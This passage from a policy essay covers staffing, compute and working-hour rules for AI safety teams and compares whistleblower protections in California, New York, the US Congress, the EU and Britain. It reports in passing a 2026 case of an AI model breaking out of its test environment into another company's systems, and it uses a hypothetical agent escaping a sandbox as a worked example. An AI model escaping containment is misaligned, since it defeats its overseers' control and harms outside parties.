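If the team received two units in its first year, OpenAI would have broken the promise on the first two readings but kept it on the third, under which most of the computing power was not due until the year ending in July 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, but it could still have argued that alignment work elsewhere in the company counted, because it had promised the computing power to an effort rather than to a named group of people.

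The pledge also shrank as a share of OpenAI's total computing capacity as the company grew, because it covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If capacity has since grown tenfold, the original 20% would now be 2% of the total.

Nobody had a clear right to the computing power either, since a researcher who sued for promissory estoppel would probably have won only money. In practice the team relied on Sutskever, whom Kahn's sources described as the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Most of the sources said the team's problems grew worse after he joined the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, though one said the problems had been there from the start.

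A better promise would give the team at least 5% of the processor-hours the company uses for research each calendar quarter, on hardware as new as the average. It would also require the company to report the figures to an outside auditor within ten days, and bar it from starting any large training run until it had made up any shortfall. The percentage is arbitrary, but an auditor could check it four times a year, and the company would have a reason to make up a shortfall quickly.

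### Testing time and working hours

Testing periods are as hard to track as staffing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's latest models, when they had previously had several months. One person who had six months to test GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months. Heidecke told the newspaper that OpenAI had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. For 2026, no developer seems to publish the number of working days between the final version of each model and its release, the figure an evaluator would need.

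Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anyone with access to the records could check whether it had waited. But employees have no right to this waiting period, and Anthropic can shorten it.

Reports of very long hours are common, though they rest on interviews and leaked memos. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that some leading AI researchers and executives were working 80 to 100 hours a week. Earlier that year Sergey Brin, a cofounder of Google, told staff working on its Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity. Neither source gives typical hours for safety researchers, and the developers don't seem to publish averages.

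American law does little to limit these hours. The Fair Labor Standards Act requires employers to pay one and a half times the normal rate after 40 hours a week, but it exempts salaried professionals who do certain kinds of skilled work and earn above a threshold. The federal threshold is $684 a week and California's is about $70,000 a year, and researchers at frontier developers earn far more than either. The Act sets no maximum hours for adults, so it allows a researcher on $500,000 a year to work 90 hours a week without overtime pay. Hourly paid testers and data workers can usually claim overtime if they count as employees.

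Britain's Working Time Regulations 1998 cap a worker's average week at 48 hours, normally measured over 17 weeks, unless she has agreed in writing to opt out. She can cancel the opt-out with seven days' notice, or up to three months' if the agreement requires it. The employer may not dismiss or penalise her for refusing to sign. Separate rules give her 11 hours' rest a day and a day off each week, and the opt-out cannot waive them.

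Because the 48-hour limit is an average, it still allows long hours before a release. An evaluator in London could work 60 hours a week for six weeks and 40 hours a week for the next eleven, and still average just over 47. The limit also doesn't apply to people who genuinely control their own hours, which may include some senior researchers. For everyone else it is fairly strong. A breach can be a criminal offence, and in *Barber v RJB Mining* (1999) the High Court held that the limit is also part of the employment contract, so the miners could refuse to work until their average fell below 48 hours. An evaluator who had not opted out could do the same in the week before a release.

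### Industries with enforceable staffing rules

Some industries can lawfully operate only with enough qualified and rested people. The table gives the main figures.

| Rule | Number | Inspector | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear operators, 10 CFR 50.54(m) | Two senior operators and two operators on site for a single running reactor | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Fines; orders to stop operating; loss of licence |
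| US nuclear fatigue limits, 10 CFR Part 26 | 16 hours' work in any 24, 26 in any 48, 72 in any seven days | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | As above |
| UK nuclear sites, licence condition 36 | No national number; "adequate" staff and money | Office for Nuclear Regulation | Enforcement notices; prosecution; orders to stop operations |
| US passenger airline pilots, 14 CFR Part 117 | 9 to 14 hours' duty for a standard crew; 10 hours' rest beforehand | Federal Aviation Administration | Fines; loss of operating certificate |
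| California hospital nurses | At most two patients per nurse in intensive care, four in emergency, five on general wards | California Department of Public Health | $15,000 for a first violation, $30,000 for each later one |

The American nuclear rule also requires a senior operator in the control room and a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running. The commission keeps inspectors at each plant, so it doesn't have to wait for a worker to complain. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed shut for about two years. The safety benefit of the staffing minimum itself is hard to measure because every comparable plant has to follow it. The table gives the long-standing numbers, but the current text may differ because a presidential order of May 2025 told the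 commission to rewrite its regulations by November 2026.

British nuclear regulation may be the better model for AI developers, because nobody yet knows how many evaluators a frontier model needs. Under condition 36, the operator works out which posts its site needs and documents them in a "nuclear baseline". It must assess how a reorganisation would affect safety before carrying it out, and the regulator can insist on approving the most significant changes. A similar condition would have required OpenAI to produce a written assessment before breaking up its six-person Mission Alignment group. OpenAI might still have closed the group, but it would have had to explain who would take over the work.

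The airline limits followed a 2009 crash near Buffalo that killed 50 people. They also give pilots a right to refuse work. A pilot who reports that she is too tired may not fly, and the airline may not assign her to the flight. There is evidence to support limiting time on duty. *Are pilots at risk of accidents due to fatigue?* (Goode, 2003) found that pilots who had been on duty for ten hours or more accounted for 20% of accidents involving human error but only 10% of duty time. The study predates the rule, so it can't show how many accidents the rule prevented.

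The most direct evidence comes from California's nurse ratios, and it is mixed. *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken and colleagues, 2010) estimated that deaths among surgical patients would have been 13.9% lower in New Jersey and 10.6% lower in Pennsylvania if hospitals there had matched California's staffing. But hospitals in different states also differ in other ways. *The Effect of a Hospital Nurse Staffing Mandate on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2012) compared California hospitals before and after the mandate. The mandate raised staffing where it had been low, but the study found no improvement in the patient outcomes it examined.

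California's nurse staffing law seems to have benefited the nurses themselves. *California's nurse-to-patient ratio law and occupational injury* (Leigh et al., 2015) links the law to about a third fewer injuries among registered nurses. A staffing rule for evaluators might likewise help the evaluators more than the public, which would make it easier to defend as a working condition.

### What the EU Code asks for

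The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a public rule on resources for AI safety. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or they can show this another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The drafters expected the duties in its Safety and Security chapter to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

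Under the chapter, a company's management body must oversee how resources are allocated to the people responsible for systemic risks, meaning the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The resources must be appropriate to those risks and include staff, money, information and computing power. The company must also promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of such a culture include staff who feel able to challenge decisions, risk managers with enough independence, and no retaliation against people who raise concerns.

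None of this sets a minimum staffing level. "Appropriate" has no number attached, and a company that falls short doesn't automatically have to stop training or releasing models. An evaluator with too little time can't use the Code to claim more herself. Enforcement is up to the European Commission, which since 2 August 2026 has been able to demand information, examine models and order recalls. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

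The word "appropriate" could still come to mean something more specific. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) accept in its opening principles that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. If most developers staffed their monitoring around the clock, a company that left it unstaffed at night would struggle to argue that its resources were appropriate. The Commission could also ask each signatory for its staffing plan and treat an unexplained staffing cut as a sign of breach. That would be close to the British nuclear system, except that the Commission has no inspectors stationed at the developers.

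### A staffing floor for a monitoring desk

Suppose a developer runs AI agents day and night and wants a qualified person to watch for dangerous behaviour at all times. A week has 168 hours, so if each person works 40 hours, one post needs 168/40 = 4.2 people. If holidays, sickness and training take up 15% of their time, the post needs 4.2/0.85 = 4.9 people, or about five. Three posts, perhaps one each for security, misuse and the company's own agents, need about 15 people.

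If a company assigns only three people to cover one post 24 hours a day, part of the week will be covered by overtime or not at all. The table shows the average weekly hours each person would have to work, in the weeks they are available, to keep one post filled.

| People for one post | Average hours a week |
|---|---|
| 5 | 39.5 |
| 4 | 49.4 |
| 3 | 65.9 |

With four people, the team in London would break the 48-hour weekly limit unless its members had opted out. With three, it would also exceed the 54-hour weekly average that American nuclear plants may use as one way to manage fatigue. So a limit on hours can force a company to hire if it has to keep the post filled and can't lengthen the shifts.

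A floor for this desk might read:

> A qualified person will staff each of the three monitoring posts whenever the Company's agents can reach the internet or change production systems. Nobody may cover two posts at once or work more than 48 hours in a week. If a post is empty for more than 15 minutes, the Company will suspend that access until someone fills the post. The Company will keep a record of who staffed each post, and any member of the monitoring team may send it to the inspector named in Schedule 1.

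The company must keep the posts filled, but it doesn't have to employ 15 people and can choose how to organise the shifts. Any team member can start a complaint by sending in the record. The clause also provides an immediate remedy, since agents lose their access within 15 minutes, long before a court could hear the case. It would still need to define "qualified", for example by requiring each person to pass a test on simulated incidents twice a year. The inspector could be a regulator or an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with nearly the same access as an employee). Staff might also try to bargain for such a staffing minimum, with or without a union.

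Fifteen people would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's workforce in September 2026, so salaries are unlikely to be the main cost for a company of that size. A stoppage could cost far more, so managers would have a strong incentive to keep a few spare people on call.

### Does a minimum number of people help?

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned in autumn 2026, thinks the problem goes deeper than specific rules or new laws. He called for more attention to culture in remarks that thezvi reprinted in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Headcount can be a misleading measure. Ten evaluators whom managers ignore may achieve less than three who can delay a release, and the operators asleep at Peach Bottom were in the control room. But one person can't watch three screens for 168 hours, however good the culture is. A minimum staffing level addresses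 a shortage of people, but the company also needs other rules, such as protection for people who report problems, to make the staff effective.

For some tasks, a limit on unfinished work would be better than a required headcount. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn, faster than it could check them. Reviewers had to judge each one that the automated checks flagged, and they fell behind. Anthropic froze changes to the environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. A rule could make such a freeze automatic by barring new environments whenever more than, say, 50 await review. The company could then meet the limit with more reviewers, better tools or fewer environments. Some reviewers also wrongly dismissed warnings as false alarms, so someone would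 have to check a sample of their decisions.

Companies could also meet a staffing quota by changing job titles, for example by reclassifying an engineer who improves a model's reliability as "safety staff". They could relabel computing work in the same way if the rule set aside a fixed share of computing power for safety. Rules based on tasks are harder to cheat than rules based on job titles. California, for example, counts a nurse manager towards the required nurse-to-patient ratio only while she is caring for patients. A developer's minimum staffing level could likewise count only people who have passed the incident test and are on duty at a post, with no other work during the shift. An auditor could compare the duty record with computer logs.

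Automated monitoring can create work for people, though companies may also argue that it will replace them and that a fixed number of staff would waste money. AI systems can watch far more activity than people could. According to Infobae, Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents and blocked about one in 47,000. That is more than 20,000 blocked actions. Another monitor flagged one or two records in every thousand for later analysis. If a company had a million such records a week and a person spent ten minutes on each flagged one, a rate of 1.5 per thousand would require 250 hours of review a week, or more than six full-time jobs. If the number of agents grew faster than the monitors improved, the company would need more reviewers.

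Still, the number of staff needed may fall, and a floor should allow for that. In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted that three licensed operators could run up to twelve of NuScale's small reactors from one control room, after the company had tested the arrangement in simulators. An AI developer could make its case for a smaller team in the same way, for example by hiding staged incidents among its agents' normal activity and comparing how many the smaller team and its software caught with how many the full team caught. If the smaller team caught as many, the inspector could lower the floor, but the full team would stay in place until then.

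## Whistleblower laws that cover AI safety concerns

A team member who sends a duty record to an inspector, or the results of a failed test to a regulator, can lose her job for it unless a statute forbids the company from punishing her. Whistleblower statutes override the contract, but each protects only certain workers who report certain things to certain recipients. She gets no protection for a report outside those limits, even if it is accurate and important.

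The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only if they work for the government. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report fraud on shareholders. A Google researcher could rely on it if she believed the company had lied to investors about its safety tests, but not if she only thought a model was dangerous. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worries safety staff is legal.

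### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, added a chapter to California's Labor Code for staff of "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026. Of the two, only OpenAI had the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large". Other companies have probably passed both thresholds since, but a dismissed employee may have to prove that her employer has.

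The new chapter mainly protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In the Labor Code text on FindLaw, these incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that injures someone, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that causes injury or property damage. LawAI points out that "covered employees" could mean anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who study catastrophic risks. An engineer who runs the computing cluster and notices something alarming can't know in advance which reading a court will choose.

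A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it comes from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

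- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A risk of exactly 50 deaths falls short of the threshold. According to LawAI, a cyberattack directed by a person doesn't count, however large, and neither do hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. A collapse in the company's share price doesn't count as property damage either, because *California § 1107.2* (Counsel Stack) excludes lost equity value.

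SB 53 offers a more practical route for reporting broken rules. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks. LawAI explains that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee, whether or not they are a "covered employee" under SB 53, who reasonably believes the company has broken one of these duties and tells the government or a manager. Before SB 53, an employee who saw her company ignore its own safety framework usually had no violation of law to report.

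#### Recipients, proof and remedies

Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with power to investigate, according to the text of section 1107.1 on FindLaw. The section doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. The section also doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper, even in an emergency.

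Under SB 53, an employee who claims retaliation must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This rule is much like the one in the model clause for an evaluator's contract, except that SB 53 sets no time limit.

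Under SB 53, an employee can ask a court for a temporary order before trial, for example to keep her job. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten colleagues into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. This remedy is unusually fast, but it can't delay a model's release.

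The fines for retaliation are small. LawAI puts California's maximum at $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for lacking a proper set of remedies and a limitation period. That seems a little harsh, because employees can still use the remedies in the general Labor Code, and those who win can recover damages and lawyer's fees.

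#### The anonymous channel

SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees anonymously report catastrophic risks and breaches of the law inside the company. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must send the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Kirsch's internal complaint at DeepMind seems to have produced no visible result, and required monthly updates would at least have shown him what the company was doing.

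Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. LawAI notes that an employee could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim if the company identified and punished her. Identifying her may not be hard, since if only five people ran the test described in an anonymous report, managers have a one-in-five chance of guessing the author before investigating. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying to find out who wrote it.

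It is also unclear what happens after someone reports a concern outside the company. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a company has broken no law, and that the state's emergency office has no clear power to make a company change course. No court seems to have ruled on a section 1107.1 claim in the section's first year, so the meaning of "covered employee" remains unsettled.

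### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, a frontier safety law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't appear to contain employee protections, though an earlier draft did. Staff in New York depend instead on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is in some ways better than SB 53. It covers current and former employees and individual contractors, and protects them when they reasonably believe that the employer's conduct breaks a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also protects workers who refuse to take part in that conduct.

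New York's law sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI observes that it can cover significant harm to a single person. A worker must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, unless an exception applies, such as when the danger is imminent or the worker expects the employer to destroy evidence. A court can order reinstatement, lost pay and, for deliberate retaliation, punitive damages. The employer can defend itself by showing that it acted for other reasons.

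It isn't clear whether Illinois's SB 315 adds anything for employees, but since January 2025 the state's general Whistleblower Act has protected an employee who in good faith reports a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. Illinois therefore seems to belong with New York, which Sayidali and colleagues name as the exception to the state laws that protect only reports of illegality. Few frontier researchers work in Illinois, so the California rules matter far more in practice.

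### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. It defines AI broadly and has no computing or revenue threshold, so it would apply far beyond frontier developers.

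Under the bill, workers could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. A reasonable belief would be enough. They could make the report to a regulator, the attorney general, law enforcement, a member of Congress, a manager, or a colleague with authority to act. The bill doesn't mention the press.

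Under the bill, a worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the US Department of Labor. If the department hasn't decided within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The burdens of proof come from a law for airline whistleblowers. As in California, she would have to show that her report contributed to the retaliation, and the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs.

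The bill's six-year limit and its absolute limit of ten years apply only to the lawsuit. A complaint has to come first. The airline law gives 90 days for that, and the bill sets no other deadline for it. A researcher who waited a year after her dismissal, thinking she had six, might be too late to file the complaint.

No contract could waive these rights. No arbitration agreement could require a whistleblower to arbitrate before seeking relief, but she could choose arbitration once a dispute had begun.

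#### Progress in Congress

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, chaired by Bill Cassidy. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to Cassidy in support. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The original bill already covers contractors, although they credit the amendment with adding them.

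In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill was still pending on 5 November. It doesn't appear to have become law by December, either alone or as part of the defence bill, so staff can't rely on it yet.

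#### Gaps in the bill

The fullest critique of the bill is *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), which urges Congress to pass it but recommends several changes. Its strongest objection is to the words "failure to appropriately respond". A worker would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and the bill doesn't say what an adequate response is. A company could point to almost any measure, such as a meeting or an extra test, and argue that the worker had nothing to report. The wording could also hurt someone who reports a danger on the day she finds it, before the company has responded. The paper recommends deleting the phrase, which would leave the standard that has protected federal employees for decades.

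The bill would also leave out many outside evaluators. Suppose an independent institute tests an unreleased model for a developer without payment, and one of its researchers sees that the developer has hidden a bad result. The developer isn't her employer, but it can withdraw the institute's access. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They cite the early years of Sarbanes-Oxley, when the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a subsidiary of the listed company. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries. Staff of federal contractors already have separate protection.

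Another weakness of the bill is that it doesn't specify whether the lost pay it doubles includes equity, and courts have disagreed about unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% in equity. If half of that pay is equity, an engineer out of work for a year would get $557,000 if only cash is doubled and about $1.1 million if equity is included. Gitau and colleagues would include equity expressly and let the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue per violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum fine would be $50 million, or 5,000 times California's maximum penalty.

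Several of their other proposals concern the time before a worker speaks or before she wins her case:

- a ban on contracts that discourage protected reports, like the rule by which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, polices such contracts;
- a presumption of retaliation if the company acts against her within 90 days of her report, as California law already provides for some claims;
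- temporary permission to stay and work in the country for a foreign employee whose visa depends on the company;
- court orders that keep her in her job during the case.

For workers on visas, the visa proposal may matter most. A dismissed worker on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave the country, but she would have to give the department 180 days before she could sue. The airline procedure already allows the department to order reinstatement after a preliminary finding, but she would have to wait for an investigation, whereas SB 53 lets her go straight to a judge for a court order.

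Gitau and colleagues would also protect workers who report violations of state AI law, refuse to carry out unlawful orders, or, in limited cases, disclose information publicly. A worker could go public if official channels had failed, if she reasonably believed they would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment, or if the danger was imminent and serious. This protection would not cover classified information. Gitau and colleagues concede that direct protection for public disclosure would be new in the United States.

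### The Great American AI Act draft

A second federal proposal could weaken the state laws while adding protections of its own. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its main provisions would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

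The draft also contains whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The draft's sponsors wanted comments before formally introducing it, and Sayidali and colleagues still called it a draft in late August. They praised its whistleblower provisions, but with more reservations than they had about Grassley's bill.

For three years, the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Lau and colleagues list the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among these laws. State laws "of general applicability" would stay in force, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

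Under this distinction, California's general whistleblower law would presumably survive because it applies to every industry. Section 1107.1 applies only to frontier developers, so a company would have a good argument that the federal act displaced it. If the act also displaced SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, employees would have fewer violations to report under the general law. California staff would lose protection unless the federal whistleblower protections were at least as strong as the ones they replaced.

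### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires every member state to protect people who report breaches of specified EU laws. Since 2 August 2026, these laws have included the AI Act. The directive covers employees, self-employed contractors, volunteers, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report, which could matter to couples who both work in the industry. LawAI notes that SB 53 lacks this protection.

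A worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach. She can report inside the company or go directly to a public authority. She may go public if the authority takes no appropriate action, normally within three months, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public interest. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had a justified reason for its actions. Member states set the compensation and penalties, so both vary by country.

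The directive protects reports of breaches rather than reports of danger in general. The difference may be small for the most capable models, because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. A worker who believes a developer is ignoring a serious danger can often describe this as a breach of those duties. This would be harder if the danger were too limited to count as systemic.

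The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and receive questions and updates through the system. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, the group behind part of Gitau and colleagues' work, calls it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI. The Office can act on reports because the Commission can demand information and examine a model. In California, by contrast, LawAI found no official with clear power to deal with a danger that breaks no law.

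A researcher in San Francisco can report to the AI Office, because most large developers sell their models in Europe. But if her employer dismisses her, she will probably struggle to use French or Irish employment law to challenge a decision made in California.

### Britain

British law protects workers who report danger as well as those who report illegality. A protected disclosure can be about a danger to just one person's health or safety, even if that danger is only "likely". The danger can also be abroad, so a researcher in London could report one in a Californian data centre. The law covers employees, agency workers and some contractors, but not people who are genuinely in business for themselves.

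A report is easiest to protect when the worker makes it to her employer. For a report to an official body on the government's list of prescribed persons, she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that body's remit. The list has regulators for data protection, workplace safety and finance, but doesn't seem to include the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. A report to the institute would therefore have to meet the same stricter conditions as a report to a journalist. The worker can't act for personal gain, the report must be reasonable in the circumstances, and she must normally have told her employer first or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The law relaxes some of these conditions for an exceptionally serious failure. Under section 43J, a contract can't take these rights away.

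A dismissed employee's whistleblowing claim succeeds only if her report was the main reason for the dismissal. For lesser punishments, such as a lost promotion, the report need only have materially influenced the decision, and the employer must explain why it acted. An employee with enough service to claim ordinary unfair dismissal can require the employer to prove its reason for dismissing her, but a newer employee must herself prove that she was dismissed for her report. The cut in the service requirement for ordinary claims to six months in January 2027 will therefore help whistleblowers, even though they have never needed a minimum period of service to bring a whistleblowing claim.

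Britain also has a quick remedy called interim relief. A dismissed employee who applies within seven days and persuades the tribunal that she is likely to win can get an order that continues her pay and benefits until the full hearing. With the backlog of cases, this could mean a year or more of salary. But seven days is very little time to find a lawyer and prepare evidence, and if she misses the deadline, she has to wait for the full hearing.

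### One evaluator under each law

In July 2026, an OpenAI model in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through an unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current federal law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told the government.

Suppose an evaluator finds that an AI agent could escape a test environment. She expects an escape to disrupt several outside companies and perhaps a hospital, causing about $50 million in damage and injuring a few people at most. Her manager promises more monitoring but says the test will start on Monday. She writes to the public body responsible for AI in her jurisdiction, and the company dismisses her.

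| Place and law | Protected? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, SB 53 | Not on the danger alone | Expected harm is below the threshold; she needs a breach of SB 53, such as of the company's published framework |
| New York, section 740 | Probably | No minimum harm, and she told her manager first |
| United States, Grassley's bill if it passed | Probably, but the company would contest it | Whether more monitoring was an appropriate response |
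| Dublin, EU directive | Probably | Whether she had reasonable grounds to think the company was breaching the AI Act |
| London, protected-disclosure law | Yes for the report to her manager; probably for the letter to the AI Security Institute | One person's safety is enough, but the institute isn't a listed recipient |

A closer look at her estimate could change the California answer. SB 53's test is whether there is a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the threshold, not whether she expects that much harm. If she thinks $50 million is the most likely result but sees a 3% chance that the agent will disable several hospitals and kill more than 50 people, she might qualify. The law doesn't specify how likely a risk must be to count as material, so she should write down the worst plausible outcome and how likely she thinks it is, as well as the outcome she expects.

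The company's published framework matters even more. If the company promises in it to run dangerous agents only in sealed environments, an employee can report a broken promise without having to estimate how many people could die. If it promises only "appropriate safeguards", her case is much weaker. Vague frameworks are harder for the state to enforce and make it harder for staff to get protection.

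If she instead expects financial damage but no injuries, her protection under New York law, British law and Grassley's federal bill would be much less certain. All three cover danger to people's health or safety, and the bill also covers danger to national security. The EU directive would be more useful to her, since a cybersecurity failure can breach the AI Act without hurting anyone. Grassley's bill covers security lapses too, but only those that could let someone acquire the technology, and an agent that attacks other companies may not move its own weights.

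Under all five laws, the evaluator may keep her job or get money, but the test could still start on Monday. Stopping it would depend on whether the public body had the power to act and used it over the weekend.

### The case against wider protection

Opponents don't seem to have published a full case against the federal bill, but three objections come up often: companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets, a report may itself reveal something dangerous, and employees can be wrong.

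One objection to whistleblower protections is that an employee who plans to join a rival could present a leak of trade secrets as a safety warning, and a frontier developer's training methods can be worth billions of dollars. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) argues that lawmakers can design protections that avoid violating trade secrets. For example, federal trade-secret law already gives immunity to someone who reveals a secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that are still legal, but Congress could extend it to them. The objection is stronger against protecting public disclosure, because competitors would also learn the secret.

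Security is a harder problem, because an evaluator's explanation of how an agent can escape also shows how to help one escape. Grassley's bill would protect her if she sent that explanation to any member of Congress, whose office may have no secure way to store it. A better system would let her give a short summary first and send technical details only through a secure channel like the AI Office's. Lawmakers could add this to the bill without limiting which dangers staff may report.

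Mistaken reports would become common if reporting were easy. Suppose 2,000 safety staff each see ten worrying results a year and misjudge one in a thousand badly enough to report it outside. They would make 20 mistaken reports a year, perhaps more than the number of correct ones. A regulator with specialist staff could manage 20 such reports, but 20 false newspaper stories could do real damage and lead the public to ignore later warnings. The risk of mistakes is therefore a good reason to set stricter conditions for public disclosure, as the EU and Britain do, but it does little to justify withholding protection from someone who writes to a regulator.

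An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work might also make a report to protect herself. A 90-day presumption of retaliation would make this more tempting. The company could still rebut the presumption, and SB 53 allows it to dismiss someone for conduct unrelated to the claim. But clear and convincing evidence is hard to produce, and companies that keep poor records would sometimes lose cases they ought to win. The dispute over OpenAI's three dismissals also depends on the employer's real reason for them.

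### Do staff know about the channels and use them?

Nobody seems to have published reliable figures on how many people at frontier developers know these laws or have reported anything under them. Some evidence suggests that staff use the channels when they know about them. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment agreements, alleging that they failed to exempt reports of securities violations to the SEC, required the company's approval for disclosures to federal authorities and made staff give up whistleblower rewards, according to CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. Kirsch, too, knew enough British law to label his complaint to DeepMind a protected disclosure. But these people are unusually determined, and some of Kirsch's colleagues hadn't known what their contracts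 said.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer either to display a notice of employees' rights and make sure remote staff see it too, or to send covered employees a written notice every year and have them acknowledge it. The acknowledgements would show who had received the notice, but an employee who signed a page about "critical safety incidents" may still not realise that she can also report a misleading safety framework.

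The number of reports would be easier to collect. Large developers in California must already give their directors the anonymous reports every quarter, so a company could publish how many it received and how many led to a change. In Britain, most official bodies on the prescribed list must publish each year how many disclosures they received and summarise what they did about them. If the government added the AI Security Institute to the list, researchers in London could report to it more easily, and the public would probably get its first regular count of AI safety reports.

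## Collective action and bargaining under US labour law

Whistleblower laws mainly protect individuals who report a danger or a broken rule. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who jointly pressure their employer, even if they have no union and the company has broken no law. But the pressure must concern their interests as employees, so a group that demands safer AI has to show how the demand relates to its members' own work.

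### Section 7 and the people it leaves out

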